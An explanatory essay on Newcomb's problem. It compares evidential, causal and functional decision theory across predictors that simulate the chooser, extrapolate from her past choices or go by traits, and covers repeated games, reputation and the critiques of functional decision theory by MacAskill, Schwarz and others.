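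For illustration, suppose that g = 3.2x(1 − x), which is 0.8 when she is evenly undecided (x = 0.5). One-boxing then looks much better, so x falls, and g falls with it. When x reaches about 0.0003, g is 0.001 and the two acts look equally good. She stops there, almost certain that she will take one box. With this formula, she becomes certain that she will take both boxes only if she starts out more than 99.97 per cent sure of it.

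Eells responded by adding an urge to reach a decision, which would push her out of indecision. Huttegger objects that this makes the result depend on her attitude to delay, which isn't part of EDT. He proposes instead that she keep examining her attitudes even when both acts look equally good, because her act is still correlated with the contents of the box and so she can learn more. In his model, g keeps shrinking while she deliberates, whatever the value of x. Once g falls below 0.001, taking both boxes looks better, and she ends up certain that she will take both, even if she had moved most of the way towards taking one.

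His model shows that Skyrms's result depends on the agent ending her reflection too early. The model assumes, rather than shows, that reflection removes the correlation. With the usual prize, reflection has to remove nearly all of the correlation before EDT recommends taking both boxes. If it reduces g from 0.8 to 0.01, EDT still recommends taking one box, because the expected payoff is $9,000 higher.

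Huttegger accepts that the defence can fail, for instance if the person choosing believes that the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions. He says that such a person does not regard herself as acting with "integrity", meaning choosing purely on the basis of her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she endorses. He also thinks CDT provides only a partial escape. A follower of CDT in this position still takes both boxes, but she believes that something other than her reasons influences her choice.

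Frank Ramsey held a stronger view, that a person's present choice is never evidence for her about the past, though it may be for other people. On his view, a follower of EDT who is sure that the prediction has already been made should take both boxes, whatever the method of prediction. Huttegger's narrower claim allows that a person's own choice can be evidence for her about the past, so the method can matter.

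### What changes if the predictor copies her reasoning

A predictor that uses group statistics makes its forecast without most of what the chooser knows about herself. She may notice a craving, a headache or an unusual argument, and any of these may reveal the forecast or give her reason to think it fits her badly. If the predictor runs a faithful simulation, the simulated person notices these things too. Suppose the chooser notices that she is leaning towards taking only the opaque box, infers that it is full, and then decides to take both. The simulation leaned the same way, made the same inference and also took both, so the opaque box is empty.

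Her leaning therefore doesn't screen off her choice. It would if the predictor had stopped at her first inclination, but the simulation continues until it reaches a decision. Given everything she knows, her final choice is still strong evidence about what the simulation chose, so EDT recommends taking one box. She also doesn't need to suspect that hidden factors are moving her. The simulation can match her because both act on the same reasons, so Huttegger's worry about integrity applies less naturally here than to a gene whose influence she doesn't feel.

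A follower of Jeffrey could reply that she will know her final beliefs and desires just before she acts, and can work out from them what the simulation did. But the simulation reached the same final state and acted on it. Her act would give her no further evidence only if she could depart from that state in a way the simulation did not reproduce, for instance by a slip of the hand.

The less faithful a simulation is, the more a chooser's private knowledge can affect how accurate she should expect it to be for her. If a simulation is right about 90 per cent of people, and most of its mistakes concern people who hesitate, a chooser who hesitates should put its accuracy for her below 0.9. The simulation may have reproduced her hesitation but still ended in the other choice.

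## What should you choose if the predictor extrapolates from your past choices?

A predictor can base its prediction only on the chooser's past choices, ignoring how she reasons and which groups she belongs to. The simplest such predictor predicts that she will repeat her last choice. It fills the opaque box if she took one box in the previous round and leaves it empty if she took both. Suppose she knows this rule and plays many rounds for the usual sums.

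Her choice can't affect the box in front of her, but it settles what will be in the next one. Let d be her discount factor, which is what a dollar in the next round is worth to her now. Taking one box costs her K today and puts M in the next opaque box, which she will collect whatever she chooses then. So

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = d × M − K,

and CDT recommends one box when d is greater than K/M, or 0.001. If she doesn't mind waiting for money, d is simply the probability that there will be another round. A 1 per cent chance of another round makes one-boxing worth $9,000 more to her than two-boxing. In a round that she knows to be the last, d is zero and CDT recommends both boxes.

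The table shows what she earns over ten rounds without discounting, leaving out whatever the first opaque box contains.

| Her choices | Total |
|---|---|
| One box every time | $9,000,000 |
| One box nine times, then both | $9,001,000 |
| One box and both boxes in turn | $5,005,000 |
| Both boxes every time | $10,000 |

If she alternates, the predictor is wrong in every round after the first, yet she earns little more than half of what she could have earned. She benefits from having a record of one-boxing when the predictor decides whether to fill the box, and she can't keep that record if she fools the predictor every time.

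Suppose the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of all your past choices that were one-box choices. Each choice then affects every later round, but its effect on each round shrinks as the record grows. In a game of up to 1,000 rounds, CDT still recommends taking both boxes only in the last round. In a game of 10,000 rounds, it recommends taking both in the last ten. One-boxing forgoes $1,000 in the current round. With ten rounds still to come, it raises the chance of a full box in each of them by about one in ten thousand, which is worth just over $1,000 in total. With nine rounds to come, it is worth only about $900.

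### When EDT and CDT disagree

A follower of EDT who knows the rule and remembers her record makes the same choices as a follower of CDT. Under the simple rule, she knows that the box in front of her is full if she took one box last time and empty if she took both, so her choice today is no further evidence about its contents. If today's choice also tells her nothing new about how she will choose later, its only other consequence is what goes in the next box, and the difference under EDT is again d × M − K. In the last round she takes both boxes because, given her record, her act is no evidence about the prediction. Knowing her group can have the same effect when a predictor goes by groups.

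The theories can disagree if she has forgotten her record, perhaps because the previous round was years ago. If she thinks of herself as consistent, taking one box today is evidence that she took one box then, and so that today's box is full. With g again as the gap between P(full | one box) and P(full | both boxes), EDT now recommends one box when (g + d) × M is greater than K, whereas CDT recommends it only when d × M is greater than K. In most rounds d alone is large enough for both theories to recommend one box. In the last round d is zero, so EDT recommends one box if g is above 0.001, and CDT recommends both boxes.

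Not knowing the rule can have the same effect, even if she remembers every choice. Suppose she has taken both boxes in most rounds but took one box in the latest. A predictor that goes by her latest choice will fill the box, and one that goes by her usual choice will leave it empty. She knows that the predictor uses whichever rule has worked better for people with records like hers, and she thinks each rule is equally likely to be the better one. If the latest choice is the better guide, 80 per cent of such people take one box in the last round, and otherwise 20 per cent do. Her choice is then evidence about which rule works better. Taking one box gives her a probability of 0.8 that the box is full, and taking both gives her 0.2. EDT favours one box by $599,000 in the last round, while CDT favours both boxes by the usual $1,000.

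### A predictor that considers her incentives

A predictor that expects a follower of CDT to repeat her past choices will be wrong in the last round, when she takes both boxes. A cleverer predictor would realize that no later predictions depend on her choice in that round, and would leave the opaque box empty however often she had taken one box before. But if that box will be empty regardless, her choice in the round before can't affect anything later either, so she should take both boxes then too, and the predictor will expect it. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Over ten rounds she gets $1,000 each time, or $10,000 in total, whereas with the first predictor she would have got at least $9,001,000.

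The argument works only if the predictor is sure that she follows CDT and she is sure that it is sure, and each extra round requires another layer of such confidence. Suppose instead that she follows EDT, and that the predictor is nearly always right even in the last round because it works through the same considerations as she does. If she doesn't know what it predicted, she will treat taking one box in the last round as evidence that the box is full, so the induction never starts. Such a predictor reproduces her reasoning, as a simulation would, rather than extrapolating from her past choices.

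If nobody knows which round will be the last, a reason for one-boxing can return even for a follower of CDT. Suppose the predictor expects one box as long as she has never taken both, and expects both boxes for ever after she has once done so. If she always takes one box, the total value to her is M/(1 − d). If she takes both now, she gets M + K at once and K in every later round, worth M + K/(1 − d) in total. One-boxing is better when

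M/(1 − d) > M + K/(1 − d),

which simplifies to d × M > K, the same threshold of 0.001 as before. The predictor is also right every time, so neither of them has a reason to change.

They may not reach this outcome. If the predictor always expects her to take both boxes, whatever her record, she can't gain by taking one, so she takes both and the predictor is again always right. Both patterns are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player would do better by changing strategy if the other didn't. The first is worth $1,000,000 a round to her and the second $1,000.

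In a single round, the agent has no later rewards to lose, so something else would have to discourage her from taking both boxes. Weber (2016) treats the predictor as a strategic player and describes a case in which the agent gets only the low reward in the unique Nash equilibrium. He also describes a mechanism that ensures one-boxing and perfect prediction, but it assumes, among other things, that the agent believes the predictor may be able to impose a loss on her if she deviates. This possible penalty discourages two-boxing in the way that later rounds would in a repeated game.

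### Does repetition explain why people disagree?

Schmidt-Petri (2004) argues in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas* that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree because Nozick's story is ambiguous. He combines Lewis's argument that Newcomb's problem is a Prisoner's Dilemma with results from game theory, and concludes that a person should take both boxes, as CDT recommends, if the game is played once, but only one box if it is repeated an indefinite number of times. Nozick's description fits either reading, so both answers can seem right.

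Nozick's problem is ambiguous here because the being has often predicted this same chooser before. The diagnosis also doesn't require her to expect another round. Even if she has been told there is only one, she has a causal reason to take one box if she thinks there is more than a one-in-a-thousand chance that a similar predictor will someday use this choice to predict her when similar stakes are involved.

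This explanation tells us less about people who have studied the problem. They still disagree about what to choose, although Neal expects most of them to accept that only a single round matters, a condition he considers uncontroversial. Game theory also supports a weaker conclusion about the repeated game than Schmidt-Petri draws, because always taking both boxes can be an equilibrium there too.

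Schmidt-Petri adds that the predictor's success needs no supernatural explanation. The dilemma is symmetric, so two players who each want the highest payoff will behave alike, whether they play once or many times. This would explain correct predictions of two-boxing in a single game. But if the predictor expects everyone to take both boxes, a player's choice is no evidence of what the opaque box contains. The symmetry therefore can't produce a single game in which EDT and CDT conflict, because that requires a predictor who can tell one-boxers from two-boxers.

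### How a reputation for one-boxing builds up

In an indefinitely repeated game, a patient chooser can escape the bad equilibrium if predictors suspect, even slightly, that she is a committed one-boxer. Fudenberg and Levine (1989) prove the general result in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. They consider one long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once but has seen all earlier play. Suppose the opponents give some positive probability to his always using the pure (non-randomising) strategy to which he would most like to commit himself. Then his payoff in any Nash equilibrium is above a bound that approaches the payoff from being committed as his discount factor approaches one.

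To apply this to Newcomb's problem, let a new predictor make the forecast in each round after studying the chooser's record. Each wants only to be right, so it fills the box when it thinks one-boxing is more likely than not. A chooser whom everyone knew to be committed to one box would get M each time, and one known to be committed to both would get K, so one-boxing is the pure strategy she would choose to be bound by. (A reputation for taking one box 51 per cent of the time would be worth $490 a round more, but that strategy is not pure.)

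Suppose the first predictor gives a probability of 0.01 to her being a committed one-boxer, who takes one box in every round whatever happens. Let m be a predictor's current probability that she is one, and let r be its probability that she will take one box this time. The committed type is certain to take one box, so after she does so, Bayes' rule gives

new m = m/r.

If the predictor left the box empty, r was at most ½, so m at least doubles. If it filled the box, m stays the same or rises. Starting from 0.01, m therefore reaches at least 0.64 after six empty boxes. From then on, the predictors think one-boxing more likely than not, even if they are certain that an uncommitted chooser would take both boxes. They therefore fill the box, and an agent who takes one box every time finds at most six empty boxes, however long the game lasts. If m started at one in a million, the limit would be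 nineteen.

The six empty boxes need not come at the start, but with discounting they reduce her payoff most if they do. In that case her discounted average payoff per round is d⁶ × M. This is about $531,000 when d is 0.9 and $941,000 when d is 0.99, and it approaches $1,000,000 as d approaches one. She can guarantee at least this much by always taking one box, so no equilibrium can give her less.

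The count of empty boxes also holds when the game has a known end. In a ten-round game, an agent who always takes one box finds at least four full boxes and gets at least $4,000,000, compared with $10,000 under backward induction. A 1 per cent doubt among the predictors about whether she will follow her incentives is enough to prevent the backward-induction result, but they must have that doubt from the beginning. If they start with m at zero, it stays at zero however many times she takes one box, and they can dismiss each of those choices as a lapse.

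Fudenberg and Levine note that their result needs modification when the players don't move simultaneously, because different strategies may then look the same to an observer. For example, if challengers stay away from a firm they expect to fight, nobody sees whether it would have fought. Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty even though the predictor moves first, because the chooser can't see the predictor's move and she makes a choice in every round, whether or not the box is full. Later predictors can therefore always learn what she chose.

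### Are past choices causes or symptoms?

In all these repeated games, the chooser's past choices cause the later predictions. A predictor can also use a record as a sign of a lasting character that influences her present choice. The same history may result in either case. Imagine two games of a hundred rounds in which a chooser has always taken one box and always found it full. In one, the predictor predicts that she will repeat her latest choice. In the other, before the first round, it scanned her brain, forecast all hundred choices and filled the boxes.

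If the predictor copies her latest choice, both theories recommend taking one box in every round but the last. If the predictor scanned her instead, CDT recommends taking both boxes every time, because her choices can't change what is in later boxes. EDT recommends taking one box as long as her choice in a round is still good enough evidence of that round's forecast. She could test which game she is in by taking both boxes once. The copying predictor would always leave the next box empty, while the scanning predictor would have left it empty only if it had forecast that she would take both boxes again.

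If there are no later rounds, the player's past choices have already had their effect on the prediction, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. For EDT, the record of those choices matters as evidence, and the recommendation depends on whether the player can see it.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of character. One kind holds back from a small gain on 80 per cent of occasions, and the other on 20 per cent. Taking one box is a way of holding back. The predictor looks up three past occasions, such as whether she returned the extra change a shop gave her by mistake, and fills the box if she held back on at least two of them. It does so for 89.6 per cent of people with the restrained character and 10.4 per cent of the others. If she doesn't remember the occasions or know her own character, then

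P(full | one box) = 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 0.738,

P(full | both boxes) = 0.2 × 0.896 + 0.8 × 0.104 = 0.262.

EDT favours taking one box by about $474,000. If she remembers all three occasions and knows the rule, she can work out what is in the box, and EDT favours taking both boxes by $1,000. It would favour both by the same amount if she knew her character instead, since in this example her choice is related to her past only through her character.

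With a hundred past occasions instead of three, the predictor in the example would almost never mistake her character, but it would still be right only about 80 per cent of the time, because people depart from their character on one occasion in five. To do better, it would need information about this particular decision. Repetition can raise that limit by making a person more consistent, as when a customer keeps ordering the same coffee out of habit.

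Some philosophers think a lasting character leaves less room for a decision than this description suggests. Neal reports that Wolfgang Spohn thinks the choice is already made before the prediction, even by someone who has never considered the question, because considering it only reveals a view she already held. Neal replies that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion. His reply is plausible for someone new to the problem, whose past conduct may be a poor guide to how she will judge an argument about boxes. It is less plausible for someone who has always returned extra change and never felt tempted to keep it.

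### A government and its public

Economists have described a repeated game of this kind between a government and the public. *Rational expectations of government policy* (Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter, 1982) applies Newcomb's problem to the public's expectations of policy, and Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, calls the theory of rational expectations "a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem". Under that theory, people base economic decisions on all the available information that bears significantly on the results, and tend not to repeat their mistakes. That information includes what people know about the government's past policy actions, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Monetary policy cannot systematically stimulate the economy to lower unemployment rates* (1978).

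In a simplified version, workers and firms agree on the year's wages based on the inflation they expect. The government then either keeps prices stable or lets them rise. If inflation is higher than people expected, labour becomes cheaper for a while and employment rises. If people expected the inflation, wages already account for it, so prices rise but employment doesn't. If people expected inflation and prices stay stable, labour is too expensive and employment falls. The table gives invented values for how good each outcome is for the government.

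| | The public expects stable prices | The public expects inflation |
|---|---|---|
| The government keeps prices stable | 2 | 0 |
| The government inflates | 3 | 1 |

Keeping prices stable is like taking one box, and the public's expectation of stable prices is like a full box. The government gains 1 by inflating, whatever the public expects, and gains 2 if the public expects stable prices, so K is 1 and M is 2. If the public expects this year's policy to be the same as last year's, then under CDT the government should keep prices stable when d is above 0.5. The threshold in the standard problem is so low that almost anyone with a future should take one box, but here a government that expects to lose office soon may do better by inflating.

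A public that also considers the government's incentives will foresee this. In *Rules Rather Than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott show that a policymaker who always does what is best given the current situation can produce a worse result overall, because this approach ignores how the policy rule affects other people's decisions. In the table, a government that always inflates because inflating is best given current expectations gets 1 a year, but would get 2 if it kept prices stable and the public expected it to.

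A government's policy this year changes what people expect next year, and it also reveals the priorities of the people in charge. When a new party takes office, people may still base their expectations on its predecessor's record, even though that record is a poor guide to what the new ministers will do.

It is less clear that EDT and CDT disagree in this case. A government can survey people's expectations before it acts, or infer them from wage agreements and bond prices, so its opaque box is close to transparent. Both theories then base their advice on the policy's effects, now and in later years. They conflict only if the public has picked up something about the government's intentions that the government can't detect in this way. The predictor must also be much better than in the standard problem, because with these payoffs EDT recommends stable prices in a single year with no later effects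 only if R is above 0.75.

Philosophers disagree about how far such cases can be resolved. In *Newcomb dilemma in development management*, Ziegler accepts that a solution Ahmed proposed in 2014 may work for macroeconomic policy, but argues that it fails for an imaginary competition between Toyota and Tesla over electric motors.

### Why the standard problem has only one round

Neal says his rule against considering later rounds probably means nobody may take part more than once. He notes that Mackie had also considered repeated play but thought it contrary to the spirit of the problem. If there are later rounds, taking one box now can earn a player more by causing the predictor to expect one-boxing in the future. EDT and CDT then usually recommend the same act, so a person who takes one box might be following either theory.

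A predictor can still extrapolate from past choices when later rounds are excluded. Neal lets the predictor use a participant's history, such as her grades. His condition on future motives would also allow a final round after many others, if she knew it was final. But a follower of EDT who knew the predictor's rule and remembered her choices would take both boxes in that round, so EDT and CDT would not conflict. Extrapolation therefore produces a proper Newcomb problem only if the predictor can learn something from her past that she cannot, perhaps because it has thousands of her old purchases and messages and she doesn't know which of them it used.

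## Does functional decision theory draw the line between methods in the right place?

Under FDT, the method of prediction matters because it determines whether the prediction depends on the chooser's decision procedure. Much of the criticism of FDT concerns cases where it is unclear whether the prediction depends on that procedure.

### How FDT evaluates a choice

FDT grew out of an earlier proposal. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, extended causal diagrams to include the results of abstract computations, and treated the agent's decision as one of those results. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe the agent's decision procedure as a fixed mathematical function, which takes her beliefs and goals as input and selects an act as output. In outline, she evaluates her options like this:

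1. She identifies the function she is computing and the input it has received.
2. She works out which processes depend on the function's output. Her own act is one, and a prediction may be another.
3. For each possible output, she supposes that the function gives it, lets all those processes vary accordingly, and leaves everything else as it was.
4. She chooses the output with the highest expected payoff.

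Write P(s † a) for the probability that state s would obtain if her procedure's output were a. FDT then ranks acts by

W(a) = Σ P(s † a) × u(a, s).

Let h be P(full † one box) − P(full † both boxes), which is how much more likely the box would be to be full if her procedure's output were one box rather than two. Then

W(one box) − W(both boxes) = h × M − K,

so FDT recommends one box when h is above K/M, or 0.001. EDT's condition has the same form, with g in place of h. The difference is that g includes every correlation between her act and the contents of the box, whereas h includes only the part that runs through her decision procedure.

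Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems, such as two calculators, compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. The predictor can use a mental model of the chooser or notes on scratch paper instead of a full simulation, as long as these represent her decision procedure accurately. Errors in the model weaken the dependence without removing it.

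Yudkowsky's example of a correlation that an agent should ignore is like the smoking lesion, except that the act is beneficial. A hypothetical gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and fond of chewing gum, but chewing lowers the death rate from 99 to 89 per cent among carriers and from 11 to 8 per cent among everyone else. An agent who follows timeless decision theory considers different outputs of her decision procedure while holding her genes fixed, so she chews.

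### Applying the test to the three methods

Suppose that several predictors each correctly predict 90 per cent of one-boxers and 90 per cent of two-boxers, and that half the opaque boxes are full. If the chooser knows nothing that sets her apart from other choosers, EDT values one-boxing at $799,000 more than two-boxing, whichever predictor she faces. The table shows what FDT implies for each predictor.

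| What the prediction rests on | P(full † one box) | P(full † both boxes) | Advantage of one box under FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulation of her that goes wrong one time in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | $799,000 |
| A trait that is merely correlated with her choice | 0.5 | 0.5 | −$1,000 |
| Her forgotten choice in an identical earlier problem, misread one time in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | $799,000 |
| Her past conduct in other matters | unsettled | unsettled | unsettled |

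FDT can recommend taking one box even when the predictor works through the agent's reasons on paper. CDT recommends taking both boxes in that case, because the agent knows that she isn't the reasoning written on the paper.

A record of past choices is harder to classify. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a follower of FDT does not imagine her decision function giving different outputs for the same input on different days. If she once faced the same problem, knowing exactly what she knows now, her earlier choice came from the same function run on the same input. If she supposes a different output today, she must also suppose a different choice then, and hence a different prediction. But if she remembers the earlier round, that memory is part of today's input and was not part of the input then, so strictly speaking she is now computing the function for a new case.

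This difficulty is greater when the predictor looks at whether she returned extra change to a shop. Yudkowsky and Soares do not provide the rule FDT would need to determine whether her procedure would also have answered differently about the change if it had answered differently about the boxes.

### Predictors that know nothing about her reasoning

William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that FDT recommends taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. For example, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, the predictor might know only where the chooser comes from. It might instead know how she has acted before. Or it might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that this is her favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave the box behind. None of these predictors seems to run or represent her decision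 procedure, yet each could do better than chance, which is enough to create a Newcomb problem.

MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, because one-boxing in Newcomb's problem was supposed to motivate it. He says that the appeal of one-boxing doesn't seem to come from a belief that the predictor ran a simulation.

One reply is that FDT should recommend taking both boxes when the prediction is based on nationality. MacAskill credits this suggestion to Abram Demski, who works on related theories. In comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, in which the act is evidence of the prediction, from functional ones, in which the prediction depends on the decision procedure. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares would want to one-box only in the functional kind. Another commenter says that someone whose box contents depend on her nationality can take both boxes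 without changing the prediction.

Yudkowsky and Soares measure success by what an agent would earn on average if she faced the same problem repeatedly, which supports this reply. A Scot whose nationality stays fixed would earn $1,000 more each time by taking both boxes, while someone the predictor simulates afresh each time would earn far more by taking one. But one-boxers as a group also end up richer when the prediction is based on nationality, so a defender of FDT who takes both boxes there can no longer treat the wealth of one-boxers as sufficient reason to take one box.

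Demski is "basically sympathetic" to the worry that FDT recommends two boxes too often, and he asks why Scots choose as they do. Suppose 10 per cent of Scots take both boxes because of a fairy tale they read as children. If the chooser is one of them, then imagining that her reasoning led to one box may mean imagining that theirs did too. But Demski adds that a change in 10 per cent of Scots might not be enough to change the prediction.

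Whether it is enough depends on how the predictor uses the statistics. Suppose 45 per cent of Scots take one box, and the predictor fills the box for every Scot if most Scots take one box. If the 10 per cent who share her reasoning also took one box, the total would rise to 55 per cent and the box would be filled, so h is 1 and FDT recommends one box. If only 30 per cent of Scots take one box, the total would rise to 40 per cent, the box would stay empty, and FDT recommends both. If the predictor instead fills the box with a probability equal to the Scottish one-boxing rate, h is 0.1 and taking one box is worth $99,000 more than taking both. With this predictor, FDT would recommend one box even if only just over one Scot in a thousand shared her reasoning.

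Another commenter suggests that Scots might be known for following FDT. In that case every Scot uses the same decision procedure as the chooser, and the predictor can learn almost as much from her passport as from a simulation.

When the predictor goes by nationality, a follower of FDT has to know why nationality predicts the choice. If the link is diet or climate, she should take both boxes, but if her compatriots reason as she does, she should perhaps take one. MacAskill objects that we can't tell which correlations count until someone explains what subjunctive dependence is. Until then, he says, FDT is more a "promissory note" than a new theory.

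### From a physical cause to a predictor in small steps

MacAskill's next objection begins with a physical process, like the lesion in the smoking case, that makes people more likely to take one box and also fills the opaque box. FDT tells the chooser to treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes. In a second case, an agent examines the process, sees that it will make the chooser take one box, and fills the opaque box for that reason. MacAskill presumes that FDT then recommends taking one box because someone is making a prediction. It seems arbitrary for the recommendation to change just because the same influence passes through an agent. There could also be a series of cases in which this agent understands less and less of what it is doing.

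An employee of the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, who had edited a related paper, answered that FDT does not recommend taking one box merely because an agent is involved. The agent in this story reads a physical fact about the chooser that would have been the same whatever her decision procedure's output. FDT therefore still recommends taking both boxes, as it does when someone reads her passport.

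This deals with the first series of cases but not with MacAskill's second, in which the physical process gradually becomes more complicated until it works like a predictor. At some step, FDT must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one. MacAskill finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change in the process could affect what the agent ought to do.

Demski replies that any theory that recommends the better option, including CDT, can switch its advice after a tiny change. For example, suppose a host tosses a coin that lands heads with probability c. If it lands heads, he waits to see the player's choice before filling the box. Otherwise, he relies on a perfect prediction made earlier. The player's choice is equally good evidence about the box whatever c is, but CDT recommends taking one box only if c × M exceeds K, so its advice changes when c passes 0.001.

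In this example, though, the stakes are small near the switch. At c = 0.0011, taking one box is better by only $100. The same would be true under FDT if subjunctive dependence came in degrees and h rose smoothly from zero as the process became more like a predictor. If dependence is all or nothing, h could jump from 0 to nearly 1 at a single step, and the advantage of taking one box would jump from −$1,000 to almost $1,000,000. Demski's reply doesn't make a jump of that size any easier to accept.

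Yudkowsky and Soares favour the view that a prediction's dependence on the agent's reasoning comes in degrees, since they say that an imperfect model weakens it. They don't explain how to measure this dependence when a process resembles her reasoning only slightly. Accuracy can't be the measure, because a predictor might forecast people's choices very accurately from a lesion that doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning.

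### Which algorithm is a process running?

MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary calculator would not. If the sign means there what it means here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the sum. If people there use a minus sign for positive numbers, it computes the same thing as ours in a different notation. Nothing inside the machine determines which description is correct. MacAskill concludes that even when a predictor simulates the chooser, FDT recommends taking one box under one interpretation of the simulation and two under another.

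One commenter replies that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning a fixed rule translates each one's answers into the other's, so it doesn't matter whether they run "the same" algorithm. If a simulation prints *deux boîtes* when the chooser would say "two boxes", she can translate and reason as before. The set-up also limits how she can interpret the output, because some physical state of the simulation leads the predictor to fill the box. She needs to know whether that state goes with her taking one box, however it is labelled.

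This answers the calculator example better than the general worry. On many accounts of computation, a physical process runs a calculation if there is a suitable mapping from its states to the calculation's steps. Some part of the American economy might then happen to match the chooser's procedure, and she would have to suppose that the economy too would be different if she chose differently. An obvious restriction is to allow only mappings that someone could write down before knowing the answers, such as "reverse the sign". A mapping from the economy to her decision would probably fail this test, since constructing it would require working out her decision first. Demski agrees that a successful account must not imply that the same computation is everywhere. He also thinks other subjects need such an account, because whether an animal is suffering may depend on the computations going on in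 it.

### Supposing that a calculation came out differently

Even if everyone agreed on which processes run her procedure, step 3 would remain difficult. A fixed function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the function in fact selects one box, supposing that it selects two is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. MacAskill says that when he tries to imagine the closest world where that sum is different, he gets one with unrecognisable laws of nature and nothing of value in it, not a world like ours with an empty box.

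Wolfgang Schwarz had pressed this point in 2018. He had refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it, and he then published his criticisms. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explains three difficulties with supposing a mathematical falsehood:

- In mathematical proofs, anything follows from a false supposition. If supposing works like that here, then if FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million, and a round square.
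- An agent who makes the supposition presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic. But basic arithmetic implies that the supposition is false, so her probabilities no longer obey the ordinary rules.
- The supposition has no place or date. It concerns what a function yields wherever anything computes it, and there is no good model of how to suppose something so general, even when it is possible.

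Schwarz's last point is directly relevant to predictions from past choices. He asks whether the function's answers to other problems would have stayed the same if it had given a different answer about the boxes. If they would have changed, he says, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. He also asks why the agent can't instead suppose something possible, for instance that she is the kind of agent who takes one box.

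Demski calls the difficulty grave, but thinks other theories also face it. He reports that for agents unsure of mathematical facts, the best formal tools so far yield only a kind of conditional probability, which is closer to EDT. He originally argued that CDT has the same problem because physics is mathematics. Another commenter replied that a physicist can define what would happen if someone suddenly changed the state of a system, even though such a change breaks physical law. Demski then withdrew his argument.

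*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, revived the dispute in June 2026. It claims that FDT gives no advice unless the predictor runs an exact simulation, because there is no fact about what one algorithm would do in an impossible world where another algorithm's output was different. The essay also considers two ways to fix this problem.

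Under the first repair, the agent asks how much money she would expect if she learned that her algorithm was disposed to take one box. But suppose the predictor checks for a gene that is common among two-boxers. Learning that her algorithm takes one box would be evidence that she lacks the gene, so the repaired theory recommends one box, as EDT does. It therefore no longer treats prediction by gene differently from prediction by simulation.

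In the second, she counts only evidence about other algorithms, so she ignores the gene, which is not an algorithm. But if a computer program reads the gene and fills the box, that program is an algorithm, and the theory again recommends taking one box. The recommendation shouldn't depend on whether a program or a person reads the gene.

These arguments show that defenders can't replace subjunctive dependence with ordinary evidence and keep the line where they want it. FDT does, however, give advice in some cases, contrary to the claim that it gives none. In the discussion of the essay, a reader imagined a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins whose programs are written in two computer languages that are identical except that capital and small letters swap meanings. A twin can prove that translating between the languages never changes what a program does, so if her procedure cooperates, the other's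 does too. The dependence is clear even though the programs differ. When it introduces FDT, the essay itself says that the theory recommends taking both boxes if the predictor checks only whether the chooser had a two-boxing professor. But nobody has supplied a rule for a predictor whose program is merely similar to the chooser's, and most actual predictors would probably be of that kind.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a response from July 2026, describes the wider debate as an impasse in which neither side will give up its intuitions. It proposes treating theories like FDT as theories of commitment.

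### When the agent can simulate the predictor

Gary Drescher devised a case in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor reasons in general terms about how such an agent decides, rather than simulating it. The agent can simulate the predictor and learn what it predicted. Once the agent knows the prediction, taking both boxes looks $1,000 better, whatever the prediction was. The predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty. A less powerful agent that couldn't run the simulation might have taken only the opaque box and found the million.

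A person could be in the same position if the predictor's rule were "anyone who can work out my prediction will take both boxes". She would apply the rule to herself, infer that the opaque box is empty, and take both boxes, as predicted.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two formal versions of the problem. In each, the agent searches for a proof that some act yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and performs the first act for which it finds one. The versions differ in what the agent and the predictor can prove. One of them uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and the other uses ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which are stronger and imply that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true.

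In the first version, the predictor searches for a Peano arithmetic proof of what the agent will do, and the agent searches ZFC proofs up to a fixed length. The agent can prove that it takes one box if and only if the predictor proves that it does. Taking one box therefore provably yields $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it takes one box, and the box is full.

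The second version swaps the systems. The predictor now searches ZFC proofs up to a fixed length, and the agent searches Peano arithmetic without that limit. The agent can therefore work through the predictor's whole search and learn what is in the box. If the box is full, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If it is empty, the best the agent can prove is that taking both yields $1,000. The agent takes both in either case, and the predictor can prove this too, so it leaves the box empty.

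A comment on the post points out that the agent's axioms don't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so one could argue that two-boxing is right in the second version. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent can prove that taking one box would yield nothing but can't prove that it would yield $1,000,000.

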